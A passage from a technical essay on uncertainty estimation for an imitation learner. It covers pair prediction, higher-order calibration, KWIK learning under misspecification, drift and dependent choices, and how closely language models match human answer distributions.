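Suppose two data sets each record a million people who reach the fork once, with a detailed and unique description of each person. In the first, everyone goes left with probability 0.5. In the second, half the people always go left and half always go right, and the descriptions give no clue which. Both data sets look like a million descriptions with a fair coin toss attached to each, so no training method can tell the two cases apart. A well-trained network predicts 0.5 for a new person in both cases, which is right in the first but off by 0.5 in the second, where the true probability is 0 or 1.

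Adding a margin of error doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a method gives each new person an interval that should contain their true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever the data are like. In the second case that probability is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so at least 90% of the intervals must contain both values and everything between them. The intervals are then just as wide in the first case. Barber (2020) proves a general lower bound on the length of intervals that rest on no assumptions about the data, in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*

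Assumptions about how inputs are related can avoid this problem. If similar people must have similar probabilities, and the data contain many similar people, the second case is impossible. A linear model relies on an explicit assumption of this kind. An ensemble, which trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as a measure of ignorance, relies on a less explicit one. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) tested an ensemble on a problem with a single numerical input and plenty of data. The networks converged on a curve that was wrong in one region, and the ensemble reported low uncertainty there. As with any short list of predictors, agreement is a poor sign of knowledge if none of them is close to right.

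### Predicting two responses at once

Johnson and colleagues avoid such assumptions by collecting two independent responses to every input. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why this helps in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Two doctors will disagree on half of such scans if the scans are truly ambiguous, but will always agree if every scan is clear to a doctor and only the model can't read it.

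The method works like this:

1. Each training example consists of an input and two responses, drawn independently from the true distribution at that input.
2. The network learns to predict the first response from the input, and the second from the input and the first response together.
3. To check a response y, the network computes its probability twice, once from the input alone and once after seeing y as the first response. The more the probability rises, the less the network knew.

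Johnson and colleagues call this "cheating", since a student benefits from seeing a neighbour's answer only if they don't already know the answer themselves. A network that already predicts the true distribution can't improve its prediction of the second response by seeing the first, because the two are independent for a given input. Changing the prediction would only increase the average log loss.

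Now suppose the network can't distinguish the inputs in some group, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. Let p be the true probability of left, which varies within the group and has mean m. If the network is calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the frequencies in the group, it gives left a probability of m. It gives two lefts a probability equal to the average of p², which is m² + Var(p). Dividing by m gives the probability of a second left after a first, so

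V = m × (P(left after seeing left) − m) = Var(p)

V is therefore the average squared error of the answer m. The table shows three groups for which the network gives the same first answer.

| People the network can't tell apart | Left at first | Left after seeing left | V | Typical error √V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All go left half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half go left 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
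| Half always go left, half never do | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two responses have to be separate draws. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that if a designer has only one response per input and uses it twice, the network learns that the second response always equals the first. V then equals m(1 − m) for every group, so even a choice known to be fair looks like complete ignorance.

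### A guarantee on average

Even when V is small, the error can be large for some inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction β of the inputs have an error of √(V/β) or more. To guarantee an error below 0.05 for at least 95% of inputs, V can be at most 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. For a group with m = 0.5, seeing a left may then raise the probability of another left only to 0.50025, and few networks are likely to be calibrated that finely.

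A designer can check V against data using pairs of responses to the same input. If left is 1 and right is 0, the product (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m) averages exactly (p − m)². The squared error of a single response, which the noisy union uses, also includes the randomness p(1 − p). But the products are noisy because each one is about 0.25 or −0.25 when m is near 0.5, so measuring their average with a standard error of 0.000125 takes about 4 million pairs.

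Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct V, which gives valid intervals for binary responses even if the network is badly calibrated. Their demonstration uses a million pairs and raises any V below 0.0004 to that value. With β = 0.05 and a correction factor of 1, the narrowest interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the prediction.

KWIK requires every prediction to be accurate, not just the average over a group. Suppose a group contains 1,000 people, of whom 990 go left half the time and ten always do. A calibrated network predicts a 0.505 probability of going left for all of them and reports a typical error of 0.05, which is correct for the group. For the ten, it is off by 0.495. A KWIK learner that made the same prediction for any of the ten would fail the run, even if an adaptive environment presented only those ten. The pair method's guarantee assumes that new inputs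 come from the same distribution as the old ones. It still holds if the imitator uses the network's outputs to choose which inputs to act on, so it can support a rule for when to ask.

### Tests on photographs, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by at least 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each category. They also made a harder version, with extra categories to add randomness and scrambled pixels to add ignorance. The table compares each method's predicted and actual squared error, summed over the categories.

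| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its predicted error didn't change. On the original images, the best version of pair prediction was as accurate as the ensemble, and both picked the right category for 94.9% of the images.

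When there are too many possible responses to estimate every probability, it is more useful to calculate C, the probability of a response before seeing it divided by its probability after seeing it. In a calibrated network, the chance that the true source would never give that response is at most 1 − C. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, C was 0.094 for a statement spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These values are close to the fractions of all digits for which the statements are true, which are a tenth and a half. Overall, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C. A few malformed statements had a C of 10,000 or more, though a calibrated network never gives a value above 1.

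In the last test, a network imitated experts who took a shortcut across a frozen lake, avoiding an unsafe patch. The experts could always see the patch, but the network's input showed it only half the time. An ordinary imitator would cross at random when the patch was hidden. An imitator that accepted only paths with C within 0.05 of 1 crossed as the experts did when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when it was hidden. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' imitator, pair prediction needs no list of models, but it limits only how often a forbidden action occurs on average.

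### What more responses reveal

Pairs of responses from the same person determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group. Suppose that in one group half the people go left 90% of the time and half go left 10% of the time. In another, 32% never go left, 36% go left half the time and 32% always go left. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of responses look the same in both. Triples also look the same. The groups differ only once there are four responses per person, which all agree 65.6% of the time in the first group and 68.5% in the second. The groups are very different for an imitator, because most people in the second never take one of the two paths.

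Ahdritz and colleagues extend the approach to any number k of responses per input. Their network outputs a mixture, a weighted list of possible action distributions. The network is higher-order calibrated if each mixture matches how the true distributions vary across all inputs that receive that output. The mixture's average randomness is then correct for those inputs, and the rest of the network's uncertainty is ignorance.

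Matching the data on k responses brings the mixture to within n/(2√k) of this ideal, where n is the number of actions and the distance between two distributions is the sum of their absolute differences. With two actions, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 therefore takes 100 responses per input. The number of inputs needed in each group also grows quickly with the number of actions and responses. To match the k-response data to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives 1,337 inputs for two responses per input and two actions, 8,546 for two responses and ten actions, and 12.8 million for ten responses and ten actions. However, two responses per input are enough to determine the average of 4p(1 − p), a common measure of randomness for binary choices.

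In their own test on CIFAR-10H, the estimates of randomness improved as k increased, and going beyond pairs clearly helped. The images with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects at odd angles or closely cropped, but people recognized them easily. The images with the highest share of randomness were mostly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them.

Repeated responses are not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's outcome, which happens only once. A designer could also ask two different people about the same situation, as in the image data sets, but the network then learns how a population chooses. V doesn't measure how far that is from any one person's habits.

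### A larger model in place of a second response

The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. Ordinary text contains only one continuation of each passage, so it doesn't show which case applies. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) use a larger language model to tell the two cases apart. If a small model is unsure of the next token (a word or part of one) and the large model is nearly certain, they label the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If the large model is unsure too, they label that uncertainty as randomness.

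They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the small model's internal activations. They measured its quality by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own uncertainty. The same classifier scored 0.79 on code. For two Pythia models, the AUC was 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code. These tests left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately certain. Including them reduced the accuracy for the LLaMA pair from 85% to about 75%.

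In another test, which resembles pair prediction, they show the small model one of its own candidate continuations, repeat the prompt and measure how readily the model copies the candidate. The AUC was about 0.7 for the smallest LLaMA model but only 0.53 or 0.54 for Pythia models, no better than the simple threshold. No theorem supports this test, because the candidate isn't a draw from the true distribution and the model never trained on pairs.

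The labels also mark ignorance shared by both models as randomness, so an imitator that asked only when the classifier detected ignorance would act alone on the questions that were too hard for both.

### Uncertainty scores and the decision to ask

Many methods score a language model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why such scores do well on standard tests, where each question has one right answer. On such questions, a model that spreads its probability over several answers must be giving too little to the right one.

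The argument fails when several answers are valid. For any predicted distribution over K answers, one possible truth matches it exactly and another has a KL divergence from it of at least ln K, so no score computed from the prediction alone can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement in an ensemble isn't reliable either. If one model assigns probability 1 to left and another assigns probability 1 to right, they disagree as much as possible, but their average is exactly correct for a person who chooses each side half the time.

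To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several valid answers. They estimated the true distribution over answers from how often each one appears in text alongside the facts in the question. For a question about naming one component of the fire triangle, the estimated shares were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. On these questions, existing methods performed close to chance at detecting how far a model's distribution was from the true one.

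The difference between randomness and ignorance matters for a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person. Suppose an imitator has correctly learned that one person goes left 70% of the time, but wrongly gives left a probability of 0.95 for another person who always goes right. The entropy of its prediction, a standard measure of spread, is 0.61 nats for the first person and 0.20 for the second. Any threshold between these values triggers queries about the first person forever and none about the second. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the error also adds more useless queries. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the same failure in question answering, where ambiguity alone makes a model's answers look likely to be wrong.

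A rule based on V would trigger questions only because of what the network doesn't know, not because of either person's randomness. If the second person belonged to a group whose members mostly go left, a calibrated network would report the variation between members. The designer would have to collect paired responses during training, and the network could still be confidently wrong in some cases because calibration holds only on average.

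Some researchers doubt that two kinds of uncertainty are enough. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by ambiguous input, by missing knowledge, and by the randomness a model adds when it samples its output. This helps an imitator because each source calls for a different remedy. The imitator could ask what an ambiguous request means and let the person choose when it lacks knowledge, but asking would not correct faulty sampling.

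### How closely language models match people's answers

Several recent studies measure the distance between a language model's answers and those of a population. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 data sets of human choices and opinions. A score of 100 means a perfect match in total variation, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. On a question that splits people 70–30, a score of 40.8 corresponds to an error of about 0.12. By the coin learner's bound, 189 people's answers would give the same accuracy with 99% confidence.

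Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement and lowered them on the most divisive ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to training that minimizes a reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a model little for leaving out answers that some people give. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks and found that reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers made predictions of disagreement worse.

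Newer models still give answers that vary too little. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated the participants of social science experiments. In one study, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each produced identical answers for all simulated participants in the same condition. A model trained on human behaviour had an average distribution error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others.

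However, a model's answers can vary about as much as people's and still be distributed differently. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average variance of people's answers to 22 questions was 0.10. Fine-tuning raised a model's variance from 0.06 to 0.09, but a statistical test still distinguished its answers from people's on at least 21 of the questions.

Different models also give less varied answers than different people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of everyday categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' responses, compared with 36% of people's. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. The people were American students from around 2004, so a broader population would probably vary more.

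How a designer asks a model for a distribution greatly affects how closely the answer matches the human one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested this with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. When models stated the percentage of people who would choose each option, their divergence from the human distribution was 0.011 to 0.023, compared with 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern for most general-purpose models. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern, ranking second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it stated percentages.

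With most general models, then, an imitator of a population should have the model estimate the percentage of people who choose each action, and then sample an action from those percentages. Sampling the model's answers directly is even riskier when the imitator consults a person whenever the answers vary, because a model that always outputs "left" never triggers a consultation, however divided the population is.

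Stated percentages don't come with a margin of error, but pairs of human answers can supply one, because the product (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m), averaged over pairs, estimates the average squared error of any prediction m. An average error of 0.12 has a square of about 0.014, and 2,000 pairs estimate that with a standard error of about 0.006. The human distribution also has to stay the same in the meantime. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants repeated 30 judgements about how likely something was, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. The full distributions showed no significant differences, although with 30 people the test would miss any gap in cumulative probability smaller than about 0.25.

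## When the demonstrator is not a fixed random source within the model class

The sample counts for coins, linear functions and lists of models rest on three assumptions: that the true function is in the hypothesis class, that the person's probabilities don't change, and that repeated choices in one situation are independent. When one fails, a KWIK learner often gives a wrong answer instead of replying ⊥. It then sees no observation, so the error goes uncorrected.

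### Confident answers from the wrong class

After 2,756 queries, all on days with full rain or none, the linear learner at the fork could answer to within 0.1 on every kind of day. For a drizzle halfway between, with no heavy bag, it predicts about 0.25, half its estimate for full rain, with a margin of 0.044. If the person never goes left in drizzle, that prediction is off by about 0.25, more than five times the margin. Because the margin is below ε, the learner never makes a query on a drizzly day, so it never corrects the error.

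The order of the situations can also make a list of models fail, but only when no model is right everywhere. Suppose one model is right except in snow, where it is off by 0.4, and a second is right in snow but off by 0.2 on all other days. If the snowy days come first, the noisy union drops the first model and then gives wrong answers on every day without snow.

*The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018) gives a version of enumeration that reports a failure if every hypothesis has been ruled out. This check is of little use when people choose at random, because their choices rarely rule out a hypothesis completely. The noisy union has no such check, since it always keeps the better of two models, even if both are bad.

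### Agnostic KWIK learning

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the assumption that the class contains the target. In their agnostic version, if the best hypothesis is within D of the target at every input, the learner's answers must be within rD + ε of the target, where the factor r limits how much worse than the best hypothesis the learner may be. With D = 0, this is the ordinary KWIK condition.

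In general r can't be less than 2, even without noise. Suppose two models predict 0.4 and 0.6 in every situation, D is 0.1, and situations never repeat. Each time the learner replies ⊥, it sees a target of 0.5, which is within 0.1 of both predictions, so it can't tell which model is the good one. If it answers 0.5 or more, the target may be 0.3, and if it answers less than 0.5, the target may be 0.7. The learner must therefore either reply ⊥ forever or risk an error of at least 0.2, which is 2D.

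For a finite list and noise-free observations, a tolerant form of enumeration achieves 2D:

1. Keep every hypothesis that has been within D of all the observed targets.
2. If the surviving predictions span at most 2D, answer with their midpoint. The best hypothesis is within D of the midpoint, and the target is within D of the best hypothesis.
3. Otherwise reply ⊥. The highest and lowest predictions are more than 2D apart, so the target is more than D from at least one of them, and that hypothesis drops out.

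This takes at most |H| − 1 replies of ⊥, as in ordinary enumeration.

The noisy union can be adapted for two fixed models, which have nothing left to learn. The algorithm answers when their predictions are at most 2D + ε apart. It also divides each difference in squared error by the distance between the predictions, so that every disagreement counts equally. The scaled difference then favors the better model by at least ε per disagreement on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality (2/ε²) ln(1/δ) disagreements are enough to identify that model. For D = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 600 disagreements, and the answers are off by at most 2D + ε/2 = 0.15. With more than two models, the same pairwise scoring gives an error bound of 3D + ε/2, because the best model's prediction may lie between the extremes, and the best model is guaranteed to beat an extreme one only if their predictions are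 more than 2D apart.

Szita and Szepesvári's positive result concerns reinforcement learning, where an efficient agnostic learner of the environment still gives an efficient agent. They also found that agnostic learning can be substantially slower than ordinary KWIK learning, even on simple problems.

Linear functions show how large the slowdown can be, even without noise. Suppose each situation is a list of 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, scaled to length 1. There is a set of about 72 billion such lists in which no two have a dot product above 0.1 in size. In these situations the person always goes right, except perhaps in one, where they always go left. If there is an exception, a linear function with that situation's features as its weights predicts a probability of going left of 1 there and at most 0.1 in size elsewhere, so it fits everywhere to within D = 0.1. But the learner can't tell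 from the other situations which one is the exception. To keep its error below 0.5, it may have to reply ⊥ in all 72 billion, compared with 10,000 times for an exactly linear function.

More samples of the same situation don't help, because the model's error there is the same every time. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the noise-free rule multiplied both observations by 100. If each target differs from the linear function by D, the prediction at (0, 1) can differ from it by 200D, however often the learner samples those two inputs.

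A designer also has to know D. If the stated D is too small, the learner may discard the best model, and measuring D means comparing the models with the person in every kind of situation that might arise. *Agnostic System Identification* (2012) aims for a weaker guarantee. Its method learns a model of a system and uses it to choose a policy. The policy is meant to do nearly as well as any other, provided that some model in the class fits well and the exploration data are good, but individual predictions can still be wrong.

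### A habit that changes after the learner commits

Suppose a person goes left with probability 0.5, and a coin learner with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 commits to that value after 1,060 choices. Later the person's probability rises to 0.6. The learner's answer is now off by 0.1, twice the permitted error, but the learner has stopped observing, so it never corrects its answer. Over the next 1,000 steps, the imitator goes left about 100 fewer times than the person would.

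One remedy is to let the person choose on a random 2% of steps, even when the learner has an answer. A likelihood-ratio test on these spot checks can then compare 0.6 with 0.5. The test should reset whenever the evidence favours 0.5. Otherwise, 10,000 checks before the change would build up about 204 nats of evidence for 0.5, and cancelling it would take about as many checks after the change. If the test raises an alarm at odds of 10,000 to 1 for 0.6, false alarms come at most once in 10,000 checks on average. Detecting the change takes about 457 checks, or 22,900 steps, during which the imitator goes left about 2,240 fewer times than the person would.

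Halving the rate of checks doubles the delay. After each alarm, true or false, the learner needs another 1,060 queries to relearn the probability, so false alarms add at most about a tenth to the number of queries used for checks.

For gradual change, the imitator can use a sliding window, answering with the frequency of lefts among the last W queries. A longer window reduces random error but includes more outdated choices. Suppose the probability rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6 over 100,000 steps. To be within 0.05 of the current probability with 99% confidence at any given step, the imitator can allow 0.033 for random error and 0.017 for outdated data. It then needs a window of 2,384 queries and must query about once every 14 steps.

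That is about 7,100 queries over the 100,000 steps, compared with 1,060 to learn a fixed probability once. The required query rate is proportional to the speed of the change and to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many queries. The guarantee holds only for each step separately, and a guarantee for all steps at once would need a wider allowance.

Querying at random times can reveal changes that a fixed schedule would miss. If the imitator acts once a day and queries every 14 days, it always queries on the same day of the week, so it would miss a change that affected only the other six days.

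Neither remedy has a finite KWIK bound, and no other method could have one if the person may change at any time, because the learner would not notice a change after its last query. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues) studies the more general problem of learning from an evolving stream that the learner can query only at sparse, chosen times.

### Choices that depend on earlier choices

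A person may have stable habits and still not behave like a coin with a fixed bias. Suppose someone takes either the left or the right path each day, and switches from the previous day's path with probability 0.6. A coin learner correctly estimates the long-run frequency of left as 0.5. But on any particular day, the probability of left is 0.4 if they went left the day before and 0.6 if they went right, so the estimate is off by 0.1.

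The person and the imitator differ in the order of their choices. This person has a 1.0% chance of taking the same path six days in a row, compared with 3.1% for the imitator. Someone who knew both patterns would need about 229 choices on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that they were watching the person rather than the imitator.

People do tend to alternate too much. In psychology experiments, people asked to make up sequences of coin tosses typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that professional tennis players at Wimbledon also switched sides too often for their serves to be independent, although they won about as often with serves to one side as to the other, as a good mixture requires.

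The habit can also change with practice. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer gave students feedback on how their sequences scored on several statistical tests, and they learned to produce sequences that those tests could not distinguish from a computer's random numbers. An imitator that had learned from a student's sequences before this training would no longer have matched the student afterwards.

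Dependence can also make the estimate of the long-run frequency less accurate. A person who repeats the previous day's choice 90% of the time also goes left half the time in the long run, but their choices come in long streaks, so the average of 1,060 of them has nine times the variance it would have if they were independent. The average is off by 0.05 or more in about 28% of runs, instead of the permitted 1%. For the person who switches 60% of the time, the variance is a third smaller than for independent choices, so the estimate is more accurate than the bound guarantees.

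The remedy is to add recent choices to the input. With two actions, a choice that depends on at most the last m choices has 2ᵐ possible histories, and the learner can treat each as a separate coin. The table gives the total for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Previous choices in the input | Histories | KWIK bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,060 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,398 |
| 3 | 8 | 11,808 |
| 5 | 32 | 56,096 |
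| 10 | 1,024 | 2,504,704 |

If the choice also depends on the weather or the bag, the learner needs a separate set of histories for each kind of day. Many histories are rare, so an imitator may take a very long time to reach the bound. The person who switches 60% of the time goes left ten times in a row about once in 7,600 steps. If the input includes the last ten choices, the learner would need about 19 million steps to collect the 2,446 observations it requires for that history alone.

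A short list of models avoids this growth. Lattimore and colleagues let each model predict the next choice from the entire history, and their bound depends on the number of models, not on how much of the history each one uses. A designer could list ten models that differ only in how often the person switches, but the bound would apply only if one of them were correct.

The added history includes the imitator's choices as well as the person's. If the imitator went left yesterday, the person may or may not avoid going left today. The learner's data are reliable only if the person responds to the imitator's choices as they would to their own, which is part of the fairness condition in Cohen and colleagues' theorems.

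### Allowing mistakes or charging for abstention

KWIK is very sensitive to these failures because it forbids mistakes, so a more forgiving rule might help. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) allows k mistakes and shows that (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are then enough for a finite class. With 10,000 hypotheses and one allowed mistake, the algorithm abstains if at least 100 hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise predicts what the majority predicts. A wrong prediction therefore leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses, which ordinary enumeration can handle. This is the modified enumeration that Balsubramani describes, and allowing three mistakes instead of one lowers its limit from 200 abstentions to 40.

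They compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg you have to go up floor by floor, but with a second egg you can skip floors. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) finds better trade-offs by using more of the structure of the class, and extends them to infinite classes.

Sayedi and colleagues still assume that the target is in the class and the labels have no noise, but their learner sees the correct label after every step, even when it predicts. This feedback would help if the class were wrong or the demonstrator's habit changed, because it would soon rule out every hypothesis. A KWIK imitator gets no feedback when it acts, so allowing it three mistakes would not help it notice the first.

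If each abstention counts as a fixed loss, an algorithm can have a guarantee that doesn't require a correct model. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) considers K experts, each with a rule for predicting and a rule for abstaining. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c. For any sequence of inputs and labels, the algorithm's expected total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K) over T steps. With 100 experts, c = 0.2 and 100,000 steps, the excess is at most 979, or less than 0.01 per step.

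That guarantee still holds under drift and dependence, but it favours the wrong behaviour for an imitator. Suppose a person goes left with probability 0.7 at every step. Predicting "left" gives an average loss of 0.3 per step, and abstaining gives a loss of c. The learner therefore minimizes its loss by always abstaining when c = 0.2 and by always predicting "left" when c = 0.4, and neither policy reproduces the 70%. The learner also sees the label only when it predicts, whereas an imitator sees it only when it abstains.

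Spot checks and squared error can solve both problems. The imitator lets the person choose on a random fraction ρ of steps, and at each check it reduces each model's weight according to its prediction's squared error. It acts according to the weighted average of the models' probabilities. By a standard result on expert advice, this average's total squared error on the checks is at most 2 ln K more than the best model's. Because the checks are random, the imitator's total squared distance from the person's true probabilities, over all steps, is on average at most 2 ln(K)/ρ more than the best model's.

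None of the models has to be right, and the person's probabilities may change or depend on earlier choices. With 100 models, ρ = 2% and 100,000 steps, the imitator's total squared error exceeds the best model's by at most 461. If the best model is always off by 0.05, the imitator's average squared error is at most 0.0071, which means a typical error of at most 0.084. This takes about 2,000 queries. But the bound limits only the total error, so the imitator could be off by 0.5 on as many as 2,800 of the steps.
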